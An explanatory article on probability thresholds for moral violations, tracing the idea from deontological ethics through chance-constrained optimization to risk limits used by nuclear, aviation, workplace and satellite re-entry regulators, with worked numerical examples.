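# Probability thresholds on moral violations, from chance-constrained optimization to the ethics of risk

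## Prohibitions when nothing is certain

A probability threshold on moral violations is a rule that forbids an act if its chance of breaking a moral prohibition exceeds a stated limit, however much good the act would do. Below the limit, the act is allowed if its benefits are large enough. The rule comes up mainly in the debate about deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would bring about the best result. Deontologists need an account of risk because almost everything people do carries a small chance of killing someone. Safety engineers, operations researchers and financial regulators use limits of the same form, mostly without basing them on a moral theory.

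The best-known examples in ethics involve no risk. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will certainly kill five people unless someone diverts it, in which case it will certainly kill one. The principles philosophers draw from cases like this are often hard to extend to uncertain ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* starts from this difficulty.

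### One case and four rules

An act's violation probability is the probability, given the agent's evidence, that the act breaks a particular moral prohibition. Suppose a driver can get an antidote to a hospital in time to save 20 poisoned people only by driving fast through crowded streets, with a 0.5% chance of killing a pedestrian. If the prohibition on killing innocent people covers such accidental deaths, the trip's violation probability is 0.5%.

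Moral advice has to work from the agent's evidence and not from results. A driver who reaches the hospital without hitting anyone took the same risk as one who kills a pedestrian on the way. Frank Jackson gave the example in 1991 of a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. She should plainly prescribe drug A, even though it is certain not to be the best of the three. The uncertainty is not always about consequences. A person may not know whether the man endangering her is an aggressor or has simply made a mistake, what exactly she promised a friend, or even what her own motives are.

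One way to handle the driver's case is to assign a violation a fixed, finite penalty, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. Suppose a moral theory permits killing an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 others. A natural model of that theory counts a killing as 1,000 times as bad as failing to prevent a death. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) proposes that if the reason against an act that is certain to violate a prohibition has weight W, the reason against an act that violates it with probability p has weight p × W. The driver's 0.5% risk of killing someone then weighs as much as failing to save 5 people (0.5% × 1,000). The trip saves 20, so it is permissible.

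An absolute prohibition is a ban that no amount of benefit outweighs. Kant held that one must keep one's promises whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. If the driver knew that the trip would kill a pedestrian, an absolute prohibition on killing would forbid it whether it saved 20 lives or 20 million. By itself, the prohibition does not determine whether the driver may take a 0.5% chance of killing someone. That requires a further rule about risk. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, compares a society that can secure its future happiness by keeping an innocent child in torture with one that can do so by taking a risk that a child will be tortured, and notes that a firm refusal in the first case entails nothing about the second.

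A stakes threshold softens the absolute ban differently, by lifting it when the good to be gained, or the harm to be averted, exceeds a certain level. Philosophers call this view threshold deontology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the example of a threshold under which one may not torture an innocent person to save two others but may do so to save a thousand. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, the driver's 20 fall far below it, so the stakes don't lift the prohibition. It is still an open question whether the prohibition applies to a 0.5% chance at all.

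A probability threshold, finally, is a limit on the probability of a violation, above which an act is forbidden whatever its benefits. Unlike a stakes threshold, it applies to the chance of doing wrong rather than the amount of good at issue. If the limit is 1%, the driver may go. If the streets are busier and the chance of killing someone is 1.5%, the driver must stay, even if the trip would save a million lives at the hospital. A stricter limit of 0.1%, the figure in the encyclopedia's illustration, would forbid the original trip as well.

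### The rule as a formula

Write P(violation | a) for the violation probability of an act a, B(a) for its benefit, K for the penalty and t for the limit. An agent who applies a finite penalty chooses the act that maximizes

B(a) − K × P(violation | a).

An agent who applies a probability threshold, in its simplest form, maximizes B(a) among the acts for which

P(violation | a) ≤ t.

Operations researchers call the second expression a chance constraint and have worked with it since 1959.

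Both formulas let an agent accept some risk of a violation, but the acceptable risk grows with the benefit only under the penalty. With a penalty of 1,000 lives, saving three people justifies a risk of up to 0.3%, saving 20 justifies up to 2%, and saving 1,000 justifies killing with certainty. When the killing is certain, a penalty of this size therefore gives the same verdict as a stakes threshold of 1,000 lives. Under the probability threshold, the acceptable risk is 1% however many people would be saved. The table applies the two rules to variants of the driver's case.

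| Chance of killing a pedestrian | Lives saved | Finite penalty of 1,000 lives | Probability threshold of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | permits (5 against 20) | permits |
| 1.5% | 20 | permits (15 against 20) | forbids |
| 1.5% | 1,000,000 | permits (15 against 1,000,000) | forbids |
| 0.5% | 3 | forbids (5 against 3) | permits |

In the last row, the supposedly stricter rule permits a trip that the finite penalty rules out, because a probability threshold alone treats every risk below the limit alike. Few people would want a driver to run a 0.9% risk of killing someone for a trivial gain when a slower route cuts the risk to 0.1%. Huemer's formulation leaves room for a remedy: below the limit, an act is permissible only if its benefits are large enough, and they may have to be much larger than the expected harm. A threshold can thus be combined with a finite penalty that governs the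 risks below the limit.

The contrast between the formulas also narrows if the benefits have a ceiling. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 units in total, and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. Weighing these finite values rules out certain killing absolutely and justifies a risk of killing only up to 10%.

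### Three answers for an absolutist

Someone who wants to extend an absolute prohibition to risky acts can forbid an act if a violation has any positive probability, only if a violation is certain, or if its probability exceeds some limit t between 0 and 1. Huemer calls these positions zero risk tolerance, maximal risk tolerance and the risk threshold view. Lee-Stronach calls them Positive Probability, Certainty and Moral Certainty.

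A rule against every act with a positive probability of violating a moral prohibition would forbid nearly everything. Driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian. Any act, including staying at home and doing nothing, might break a promise the agent made years ago and has forgotten, so on an absolutist view of promises every act would be wrong. Courts would have to close, because no court can be completely certain of a defendant's guilt. Lee-Stronach calls this the Paralysis Problem.

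Modeling an absolute prohibition as a penalty leads to the same result. The penalty has to be infinite to outweigh every possible benefit, and infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of a short drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. Even if the chance that the drive kills someone is one in 100 million, its expected penalty is infinite and the friend must go without. Smith also imagines a doctor with three effective medicines for a fatal disease, which have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. All three have the same infinite expected penalty, so the calculation gives the doctor no reason to prefer the safest.

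One can repair the ranking of the medicines by giving each act two scores, one for deaths and one for lesser harms, and comparing acts on the second only when they tie on the first. The doctor then has to choose the safest medicine. But the drive to the pharmacy is still ruled out, because a one-in-100-million chance of a death is worse on the first score than no chance, so the headache is never considered. To permit the drive, Smith adds a cut-off below which a risk is *de minimis*, meaning small enough to ignore in a decision. This threshold is more lenient than Huemer's because a risk below it may be left out of the calculation altogether.

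Some absolutists would instead narrow the prohibition to intended killing. The driver with the antidote intends no harm, so setting off would break no rule, and a ban at any positive probability looks less absurd. Huemer doubts that this is enough, because an agent may be quite sure of intending to harm a particular man but unsure whether the man is innocent. Absolutists must still decide how probable his innocence must be before harming him is forbidden regardless of the benefits, and the same three answers are available.

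Forbidding an act only when a violation is certain has the opposite defect. It would forbid almost nothing, since hardly anything is certain. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, describes a man with tickets to an afternoon game who vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house that day and has no way to reach her. Under the certainty rule, he could be 99% sure of the promise and still go. The driver, likewise, could set off with a 99.9% chance of killing someone, provided that the antidote would do enough good. Tarsney also sets aside a rule that the man may go if and only if he did not in fact promise, because the man does not know whether he promised and so cannot use the rule.

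That leaves a limit somewhere in between, and much of the recent debate has been about such limits. The limit can vary by prohibition. An absolutist might allow a 10% chance of breaking a promise but only a 0.1% chance of killing someone. The appeal is that people can drive and courts can convict, while an act that very probably kills an innocent person stays forbidden no matter what it would achieve.

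### How permitted risks add up

The difficulty comes with repetition. If one act has violation probability p, the chance that it passes without a violation is 1 − p. For two independent acts the chance that both do is (1 − p)², and for n of them it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For two acts this equals 2p − p², slightly less than double the risk of one. It rises with each further act and approaches 1 as the number of acts grows.

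Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities to act. Each act brings a benefit of 1 and has a 0.4% probability of a violation, the risks are independent, and the limit is 1%. Each act on its own is well below the limit. The probability of at least one violation grows over the series as follows.

| Acts taken | Total benefit | Probability of at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8% |
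| 3 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 3.9% |
| 50 | 50 | 18.2% |
| 100 | 100 | 33.0% |

An agent who checks each act separately performs all 100 and ends with about a one-in-three chance of having violated the prohibition. If the agent instead applies the same limit to the whole series, they have to stop after two acts, because the third takes the total risk past 1%.

A finite penalty avoids this conflict. If each violation carries a penalty of K, a single act is worth taking when 0.4% of K is less than its benefit of 1, so K must be below 250. The full series has a benefit of 100 and an expected 0.4 violations, so it is worth taking under the same condition. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, and later Huemer, treated the mismatch between single acts and series as a serious objection to probability thresholds.

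The 33% figure assumes that the acts' risks are independent. If all 100 acts depended on a single unknown fact, so that either all or none were violations, the probability of at least one violation would stay at 0.4%. If at most one act could be a violation, it would be 40%. A limit on each act alone cannot distinguish these cases.

Someone also has to choose the 1% limit, and nothing in the example favours it over 0.5% or 2%. Keeping to any limit means giving up the benefits of the acts it rules out, which raises the suspicion that the limit is really a way of weighing violations against benefits. An agent who wants all 100 benefits can pass the test by presenting them as 100 separate decisions, although a single decision to take them all would fail, so the result depends on what counts as one act. The 100 risks of 0.4% could all fall on one person or be spread across 100 strangers, and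 it is not obvious that the two are equally objectionable. It is also unclear how many decisions, and whose, should count towards the total.

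## Optimization with a limit on the probability of failure, from 1959

Chance constraints came out of a project to schedule heating-oil production for Standard Oil of New Jersey in the 1950s. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, two founders of operations research (the mathematical study of how organizations should plan), worked on it with G. H. Symonds of Esso Standard Oil. The company had to decide how much oil to make and store before anyone knew how cold the winter would be. It also had to divide production among refineries with limited storage and keep minimum supplies on hand (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958, *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*).

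They first modeled the problem as a game against nature, in which the planner prepares for the worst possible weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall two difficulties with this. First, the worst-case solution treats the weather as an opponent that knows the company's plans and wants to defeat them. Second, as the main supplier of a product of national importance, the company had a policy of meeting all demand, but no plan could do this every winter because demand would sometimes exceed all its resources. This had already happened several times, and ending the shortages had taken extraordinary measures outside the company's control.

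A penalty for unmet demand also fits poorly with a policy of supplying everyone, because a planner who is charged a fixed amount per missing barrel will leave customers short whenever supplying them would cost more than the charge. Someone would also have had to price emergency measures that the company didn't control. George Dantzig's linear programming under uncertainty, published in 1955, lets a planner correct a plan at a cost once demand is known. Early work on it assumed that some correction would always be available, but in the worst winters the company had none.

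Charnes and his coworkers wanted to state the policy as a rule that holds almost all the time. In *Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Cooper (1959) turned this idea into a general method for planning over time. The method produces a decision rule, such as a formula that sets each month's production from the demand observed so far. To do this, it first finds the best probability distributions for the decisions, then approximates them as closely as possible with rules of a simple prescribed form.

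For a single decision x, the problem has the same form as the threshold rule for moral violations: maximize

E[B(x)] subject to P(failure | x) ≤ ε,

where E is the expected value and ε is the probability threshold. Many authors write the condition as a required reliability, P(success | x) ≥ 1 − ε. Setting ε to zero brings back the guarantee against every outcome. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, a survey of the field, give 5% or less as the typical choice of a cautious decision maker. Electricity companies use the form to limit the chance that demand exceeds generating capacity, and retailers use it to limit the chance of running out of stock.

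### How much oil to stock

Suppose a supplier has to fill a depot before the winter. Demand D follows a normal distribution with a mean μ of 100,000 barrels and a standard deviation σ of 10,000. Storage costs money, so the supplier wants the smallest stock x for which

P(D > x) ≤ ε, or equivalently P(D ≤ x) ≥ 1 − ε.

Subtracting the mean from demand and dividing by the standard deviation gives a standard normal variable Z, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The condition becomes

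P(Z ≤ (x − μ)/σ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Let z be the value that Z stays below with probability 1 − ε. The condition then holds exactly when (x − μ)/σ is at least z, which means

x ≥ μ + zσ.

This last line contains no random quantities. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, call such a reformulation a deterministic equivalent. The supplier needs 116,450 barrels for ε = 5%, where z is 1.645, and 123,260 for ε = 1%, where z is 2.326. Stocking only the average demand would leave a 50% chance of a shortage. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 16,450 extra barrels, reducing it from 5% to 1% takes another 6,810, and reducing it from 1% to 0.1% takes another 7,640. Because a normal distribution has no upper limit, no amount of stock reduces the chance to zero.

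The same derivation works when a plan combines several uncertain quantities. Let Y be the amount by which the plan overshoots a limit, so that the plan fails if Y is positive. If Y is normally distributed, the deterministic equivalent is

E(Y) + z × SD(Y) ≤ 0,

where SD is the standard deviation. The planner's choices now affect the standard deviation as well as the mean, so the condition is no longer linear. Hillier (1966), in *Chance-Constrained Programming with 0-1 or Bounded Decision Variables*, replaced it with slightly stricter and slightly looser linear conditions, which ordinary linear programming could handle.

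### Separate limits and joint limits

A company with ten depots can apply an individual chance constraint to each, limiting each depot's chance of a shortage to 1%. If the shortages are independent, the chance that at least one depot runs short is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. *Chance Constraints* (Jensen, 2004), a page of the online textbook *Operations Research Models and Methods*, reports a similar result for a small linear program. With a 10% limit on each of five independent constraints, the formula gives a 41% chance of breaking at least one, and a simulation of 1,000 cases gave 38%.

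A joint chance constraint instead limits the probability that at least one of the failures occurs. Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, worked out the mathematics for linear programs. Prékopa (1973), in *Contributions to the theory of stochastic programming*, allowed infinitely many possible failures, which covers a requirement that must hold at every moment of a period.

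Separate limits can fail badly. Van Ackooij, Henrion and colleagues (2009), in *On probabilistic constraints induced by rectangular sets and multivariate normal distributions*, planned water releases from two connected hydropower reservoirs over eight hours, in 32 intervals. The water in each reservoir had to stay between a lower and an upper bound. One plan had a 90% probability of meeting each bound in each interval separately, as water managers still often required. Another had a 90% probability of meeting all the bounds in all the intervals together. The researchers then simulated 100 patterns of inflow. Under the separate limits, some of these inflows pushed the smaller reservoir out of bounds in every interval. Under the joint limit, the water mostly stayed within bounds.

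Joint probabilities are hard to calculate, because they depend on how the failures are related. The standard safe shortcut is the union bound, which holds however they are related:

P(at least one of n failures) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ,

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the separate failures. The sum counts any case with two failures twice, so it can overstate the joint probability but never understate it. To keep the total risk across ten depots to 1%, the company can therefore give each depot a limit of 0.1%. It then stocks about 130,900 barrels per depot, against 123,260 under separate limits of 1%. The shares don't have to be equal, and a company can save money by allowing more risk at depots where safety is expensive.

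The shortcut wastes more when depots tend to run short together. If shortages are independent, the waste is negligible, since the exact limit for each depot would be 0.1005%. But one cold winter could cause shortages at all ten depots. If they always ran short at the same time, a limit of 1% at each would keep the joint risk to 1%, and the shortcut would make the company store about 76,000 barrels more than it needed.

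### Why the problem is hard

Solvers work best when the set of permitted plans is convex, which means that any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted. Chance constraints often break this condition. In an example from Küçükyavuz and Jiang, a plan has to cover two uncertain requirements at once with a probability of at least 60%. Covering 0.75 units of the first and 1.25 of the second has a 66% chance of success, and covering 0.5 and 1.5 has a 70% chance. The plan halfway between them, 0.625 and 1.375, has only a 46% chance, because it falls just short in cases that one or the other would have covered. A solver that improves a plan by small steps can therefore get stuck at one permitted plan and never reach a better one. Problems with joint chance constraints are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them quickly.

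If the depots' demands are independent, the probability that none runs short is the product of their separate probabilities of having enough. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and when demand is normally distributed, each term is concave, which makes the permitted set convex. Miller and Wagner found that such a transformation works for an important class of problems with random requirements, but not when the coefficients of the decision variables are random. Prékopa built a general theory around distributions with this concavity property, which are called log-concave.

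Even for a single plan, the probability of failure can be difficult to find. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, point out that simulation may be the only way to check a constraint, and takes too much computation when ε is small. If the true chance of a shortage is 1%, a planner who simulates 1,000 winters expects 10 shortages but could easily see 4 or 16. Checking a limit of one in a million would take many millions of simulated winters.

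In sample average approximation, one of the main methods in the recent survey, the planner draws a sample of outcomes and accepts a plan that fails in at most a fraction ε of them. This is simple for a single depot. With 1,000 simulated winters and a 5% limit, the supplier ignores the 50 highest demands and stocks enough for the next highest. With several constraints, the solver must also use a yes-or-no variable for each outcome to select which ones to ignore. Another method, the scenario approach, requires the plan to succeed in every sampled outcome. It is easier to compute but needs a large sample. For a problem with 200 decision variables and a 1% limit, Nemirovski and Shapiro calculate that a standard formula needs 285,063 outcomes for 99% confidence that the plan meets the limit. They propose convex conditions that are stricter than the original constraint but easier to work with.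 One of these uses conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance.

The assumed distribution may also be wrong. A planner who knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand can still use Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, as Hillier noted in 1966. It replaces z with √((1 − ε)/ε), which is 4.36 for a 5% limit and 9.95 for 1%. The supplier's stock would have to rise from 116,450 to about 143,600 barrels for a 5% limit, and from 123,260 to about 199,500 for 1%. These stocks are large enough for even the worst distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and Hillier warned that they are usually far larger than necessary.

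Distributionally robust optimization generalizes this precaution by requiring the limit to hold for every distribution in a chosen set. The set may contain all distributions with certain means and variances, or all those within a certain Wasserstein distance of the observed data. Wasserstein distance measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. A larger set gives more protection but makes the best permitted plan more expensive. The planner therefore has to make two judgments about caution, the size of the set and the value of ε.

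### What the limit leaves open

ε is an input to the mathematics, and Jensen writes that there is no general guidance on how to set the risks. In his example, raising the risk allowed on each constraint from 10% to 20% raises the best attainable value from 94.5 to 105.2, but it also raises the chance of breaking at least one constraint from 38% to 65%. Whoever sets the limit must decide whether that exchange is worthwhile, and later critics asked whether this decision implicitly puts a value on avoiding failure.

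Some limits on the probability of failure are impossible to meet. In the hydropower problem, no release plan could meet all the level requirements with a probability above 95%, so a joint limit of 1% would have ruled out every plan. Reaching 95% also meant giving up on selling electricity when prices were high. *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Kirby, 1965) develops a related approach, in which the planner chooses a satisfactory level of benefit and maximizes the probability of reaching it, with no credit for any benefit beyond that level. The paper connects this to what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or settling for a result that is good enough.

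A chance constraint also treats all failures alike, however severe. A 1% limit permits a plan with a 0.9% chance of a shortage of 50,000 barrels and forbids one with a 2% chance of a shortage of 100 barrels. Optimization can make this worse, because the planner chooses which failures to accept. Charnes and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, choosing the best plan amounts to choosing a set of outcomes to cover whose total probability is high enough. To save money, the planner leaves out the outcomes that cost most to cover. For the heating-oil supplier, these are the coldest winters, when customers need oil most. Prékopa's 1973 model keeps the limit on probability but also accounts for severity, through penalties in the objective and constraints on conditional expectations.

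## How safety engineers chose their numbers, from 1967

Operations researchers could leave the value of ε to the client, but regulators of reactors, aircraft and chemical plants had to choose it themselves and defend the choice in public. They also had to account for the severity of a failure, since a reactor can leak a little radioactivity or a great deal.

### Curves, comparisons and fractions

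In the 1960s, a reactor's designers usually had to show that it could withstand the worst "credible" accident, and they disregarded anything worse. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority objected in *Siting Criteria: A New Approach* (1967) that no logical line separates credible accidents from incredible ones. He proposed plotting accidents on a graph, with the amount of radioactive iodine released on one axis and the expected frequency on the other, and drawing a limit line. If the line had required a release ten times as large to be ten times as rare, frequency multiplied by size would have been the same all along it. Farmer made his line steeper, so that a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk to any member of the public from a reactor that kept to this line, and suggested that it would be negligible.

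Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for a starting point for such a curve in the risks people already accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared deaths per hour of exposure with estimated benefits for activities such as hunting, driving, flying and using electricity. For similar benefits, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be about eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. A limit of this kind therefore rises with the benefit instead of staying at a fixed probability.

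Starr estimated that conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and he used this figure as a standard for nuclear plants. By that standard, a reactor of the same size would be no worse if it killed 400 people in one accident per century. The method assumes that people knew the risks and had a choice, but someone living downwind of a coal plant may have had nowhere else to live. Otway and Cohen (1975) re-examined Starr's benefit-risk relationships in *Revealed Preferences* and pointed to surveys as the other way to find out which risks people accept.

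The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals as a fraction of the risks people already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to each of two risks, the average nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident and the local risk of dying of cancer. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the first goal works out at 1 in 2 million a year, and the second is about 1 in 500,000. Both are aims for the regulator, and individual plants don't have to prove they meet them. According to the NRC's history of the goals, the commission issued a first version in 1983, evaluated it, and adopted the final one in 1986. Many in the industry had argued for 1% instead of 0.1%.

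In practice, NRC staff mostly use a simpler test, a core damage frequency of no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If each of the roughly 95 American reactors were at that level, the country could expect about one damaged core a century. The 0.1% limit also doesn't cap total risk, because it covers only what reactors add. If 100 other industries were each allowed to add 0.1%, they could together add 10%.

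### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators started from a total and divided it. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the method to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. That gave a total for system faults of

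10⁻⁶ × 10% = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

Checking this total would have meant analyzing every hazard on the airplane and adding up the results, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an airplane has no more than 100 "catastrophic failure conditions", such as the loss of all flight controls, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

This is the same union bound used for the ten depots, and it works only if the count of 100 is right. If there were 300 such conditions, each at its limit, the total would be three times the target.

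Less severe failures have looser limits.

| Failure condition | Typical effect on passengers | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion |

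The word "about" matters, because the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit for the last two rows.

In words, a catastrophic failure condition must be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the whole operating life of all airplanes of a type. Suppose a type has 2,000 airplanes that each fly 50,000 hours, or 100 million hours in all. A single condition at the limit has a 9.5% chance of occurring at least once, which roughly fits the description. But 100 conditions at the limit would cause about ten accidents. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them isn't enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

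It also sets rules that a low overall probability of catastrophe is not enough to satisfy. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If a catastrophe needs two failures and one of them can go unnoticed for several flights, the hidden failure must have a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. In the FAA's worked example, one pair of failures has a combined probability of one in a billion but still breaks this rule, because the hidden one has a probability of 4 in 1,000. Without the rule, a designer could let a backup system become unreliable as long as the main system was reliable enough to compensate.

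### A limit joined to a price

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses two levels of risk. It first set them out for nuclear power stations and extended them to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A risk above the upper level is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances, and one below the lower level is "broadly acceptable". Between the two levels, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major hazards, treats a risk as tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

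The upper level is an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The lower level is 1 in a million for both. These figures are guidelines, but the law requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. That duty applies even below the lower level, where HSE will not usually press for further reductions but employers should still take obvious, cheap precautions.

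"Reasonably practicable" has had a fairly definite meaning since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mine roadway that collapsed and killed a miner. An employer has to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is stricter than a simple cost-benefit test, which would let the employer refuse as soon as the cost exceeded the benefit.

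Suppose 100 workers each face an annual risk of death of 1 in 5,000, and new equipment would halve it for 20 years. The equipment would prevent

100 × 0.0001 × 20 = 0.2 deaths.

At £2 million per death prevented, roughly the value used in British government appraisals, this is worth £400,000. HSE has no fixed formula for gross disproportion, but evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station suggested a factor of about 3 for workers, and between 2 and 10 for the public, rising with the risk. With a factor of 3, the employer has to buy the equipment if it costs £1 million but may refuse if it costs £2 million. If each worker's risk were 1 in 500, however, the employer would have to bring it below 1 in 1,000 or stop the work, whatever the cost.

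The scheme thus combines a probability threshold with a finite penalty. In effect, the employer minimizes

cost + c × K × (expected deaths), subject to each person's risk ≤ t,

where K is the value of preventing a death, c is the disproportion factor and t is the upper level. The price applies to everyone's risk added together, while the limit protects each person separately. Doubling the workforce doubles what the employer must spend on a precaution that protects everyone, but leaves the limit where it was.

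Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), applies the same scheme to reactors. The ONR describes its numerical targets for accidents, which are not legal limits either, as reference levels derived from arguments at public inquiries and from government policy on the relative risks of different activities.

### Risk to one person and risk of a disaster

A limit on individual risk is no stricter for a plant beside a town than for a remote one. If a chemical plant has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill everyone nearby, each neighbor's annual risk is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of HSE's upper level for the public, whether there are 5 neighbors or 5,000.

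Regulators therefore also limit societal risk, the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. The usual tool is an F–N curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. A typical limit line has the form

F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ,

where C sets the height of the line and a its steepness. The condition works like a separate chance constraint for every possible death toll.

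HSE gives one point on such a line. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts often draw the line through that point with a = 1 and C = 0.01. The limit for killing 5,000 or more is then 1 in 500,000 a year, so the plant beside the town fails by a factor of five, while the same plant with 5 neighbors passes easily. The Netherlands long used a stricter guideline with a = 2, under which accidents ten times as deadly had to be 100 times as rare. It allowed accidents with 10 or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years and those with 100 or more at most once in 10 million.

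Choosing a means judging whether 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 deaths in separate accidents. Societal risk can rise with no change at the plant, because a town grows towards it. British planning authorities must ask HSE for advice on proposed developments within a set distance of a hazardous site, but they can weigh that advice against other considerations.

### One in 10,000 for every satellite

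Most F–N limits apply to a single site, and the limit for spacecraft falling back to Earth applies to a single object. In 2001, the US government adopted a guideline that the risk of a casualty from a re-entering spacecraft should be less than 1 in 10,000. A casualty here is a person struck by a piece of debris with more than 15 joules of energy, enough to cause serious injury or death. For most orbits, the limit corresponds to debris that endangers an area of about 7 square meters. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites, adopted the same limit in its 2020 rules and specified that it applies to an "individual spacecraft".

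When the guideline appeared, few satellites re-entered each year. SpaceX has since applied for a second-generation Starlink internet network of 30,000 satellites. The FAA's *Risks Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Large Constellations* (2021), a technical report by the Aerospace Corporation, gives these satellites a design life of five years, so about 6,000 would re-enter every year. If each were exactly at the limit and the risks were independent, the total risk would grow as follows.

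| Re-entries | Expected casualties | Chance of at least one casualty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 6,000 (one year) | 0.6 | 45% |
| 30,000 (the whole constellation, once) | 3 | 95% |

The rule therefore permits an operator to cause about three casualties with every generation of satellites. The satellites' risks are probably not independent, though, because they share a design. Suppose a regulator is 90% sure that the satellites burn up completely, and thinks that otherwise each has a casualty risk of 1 in 10,000. The risk per satellite is then 1 in 100,000. Treating the satellites as independent gives a 26% chance of at least one casualty from 30,000 re-entries. The correct figure is 9.5%, because either they all burn up completely or every one of them carries the 1 in 10,000 risk.

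The first Starlink satellites each had a casualty risk of about 1 in 20,000 and passed the test. For the 12,000 satellites that SpaceX had permission to launch, that meant 0.6 expected casualties. According to *Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada* (2021), this overall risk became known only after the FCC had approved the satellites. SpaceX changed the design so that the satellites would burn up completely.

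How well this works is disputed. The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), a report to Congress, estimated that debris from 12 planned constellations would injure or kill 0.6 people a year by 2035 if parts of Starlink satellites survived re-entry. (This figure is unrelated to the 0.6 in the table.) Starlink accounted for over 85% of the expected risk. SpaceX had reported that no debris would survive, and it publicly contested the estimate. The FAA accepted that the risk would hardly rise if SpaceX was right, and recommended settling the question.

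In February 2026, Ewan Wright of the University of British Columbia and colleagues estimated the risk of casualties if only the smallest lethal amount of debris from each satellite reached the ground. *Satellite megaconstellations continue to grow. Could their debris fall on us?*, by the space journalist Leonard David, reports that they found a 40% collective risk from 73,369 satellites in 11 constellations. The risk per satellite would be less than a tenth of the official limit. *Cow-culation* (Lawler, Bannister and Revell, 2026), an April Fools' paper on the danger to cattle, quotes the same team's figure of 20% for 30,000 Starlink satellites alone.

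Spread over 8 billion people, 0.6 casualties a year is an annual risk of about 1 in 13 billion per person. The FAA argued that individual risk is a better measure than collective risk because casualties from space activities are so rare. But almost any activity that spreads its danger across the whole world would pass a test based on individual risk. A thousand times as much debris would cause 600 casualties a year and still leave the average person's risk far below HSE's "broadly acceptable" level. Whether individual or total risk should count is partly a moral question.

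### What regulators have done about the total

The US government's guideline has recommended since 2019 that large constellations limit their cumulative risk, but it gives no number. In 2020, the FCC asked for comments on whether to set a limit for whole systems. Companies that had or planned large constellations preferred a limit per satellite, while others preferred a cumulative limit. The FAA reported in 2023 that the FCC still did not regulate collective risk. In a 2024 order, the FCC listed casualty risk among the subjects on which it had sought comment.

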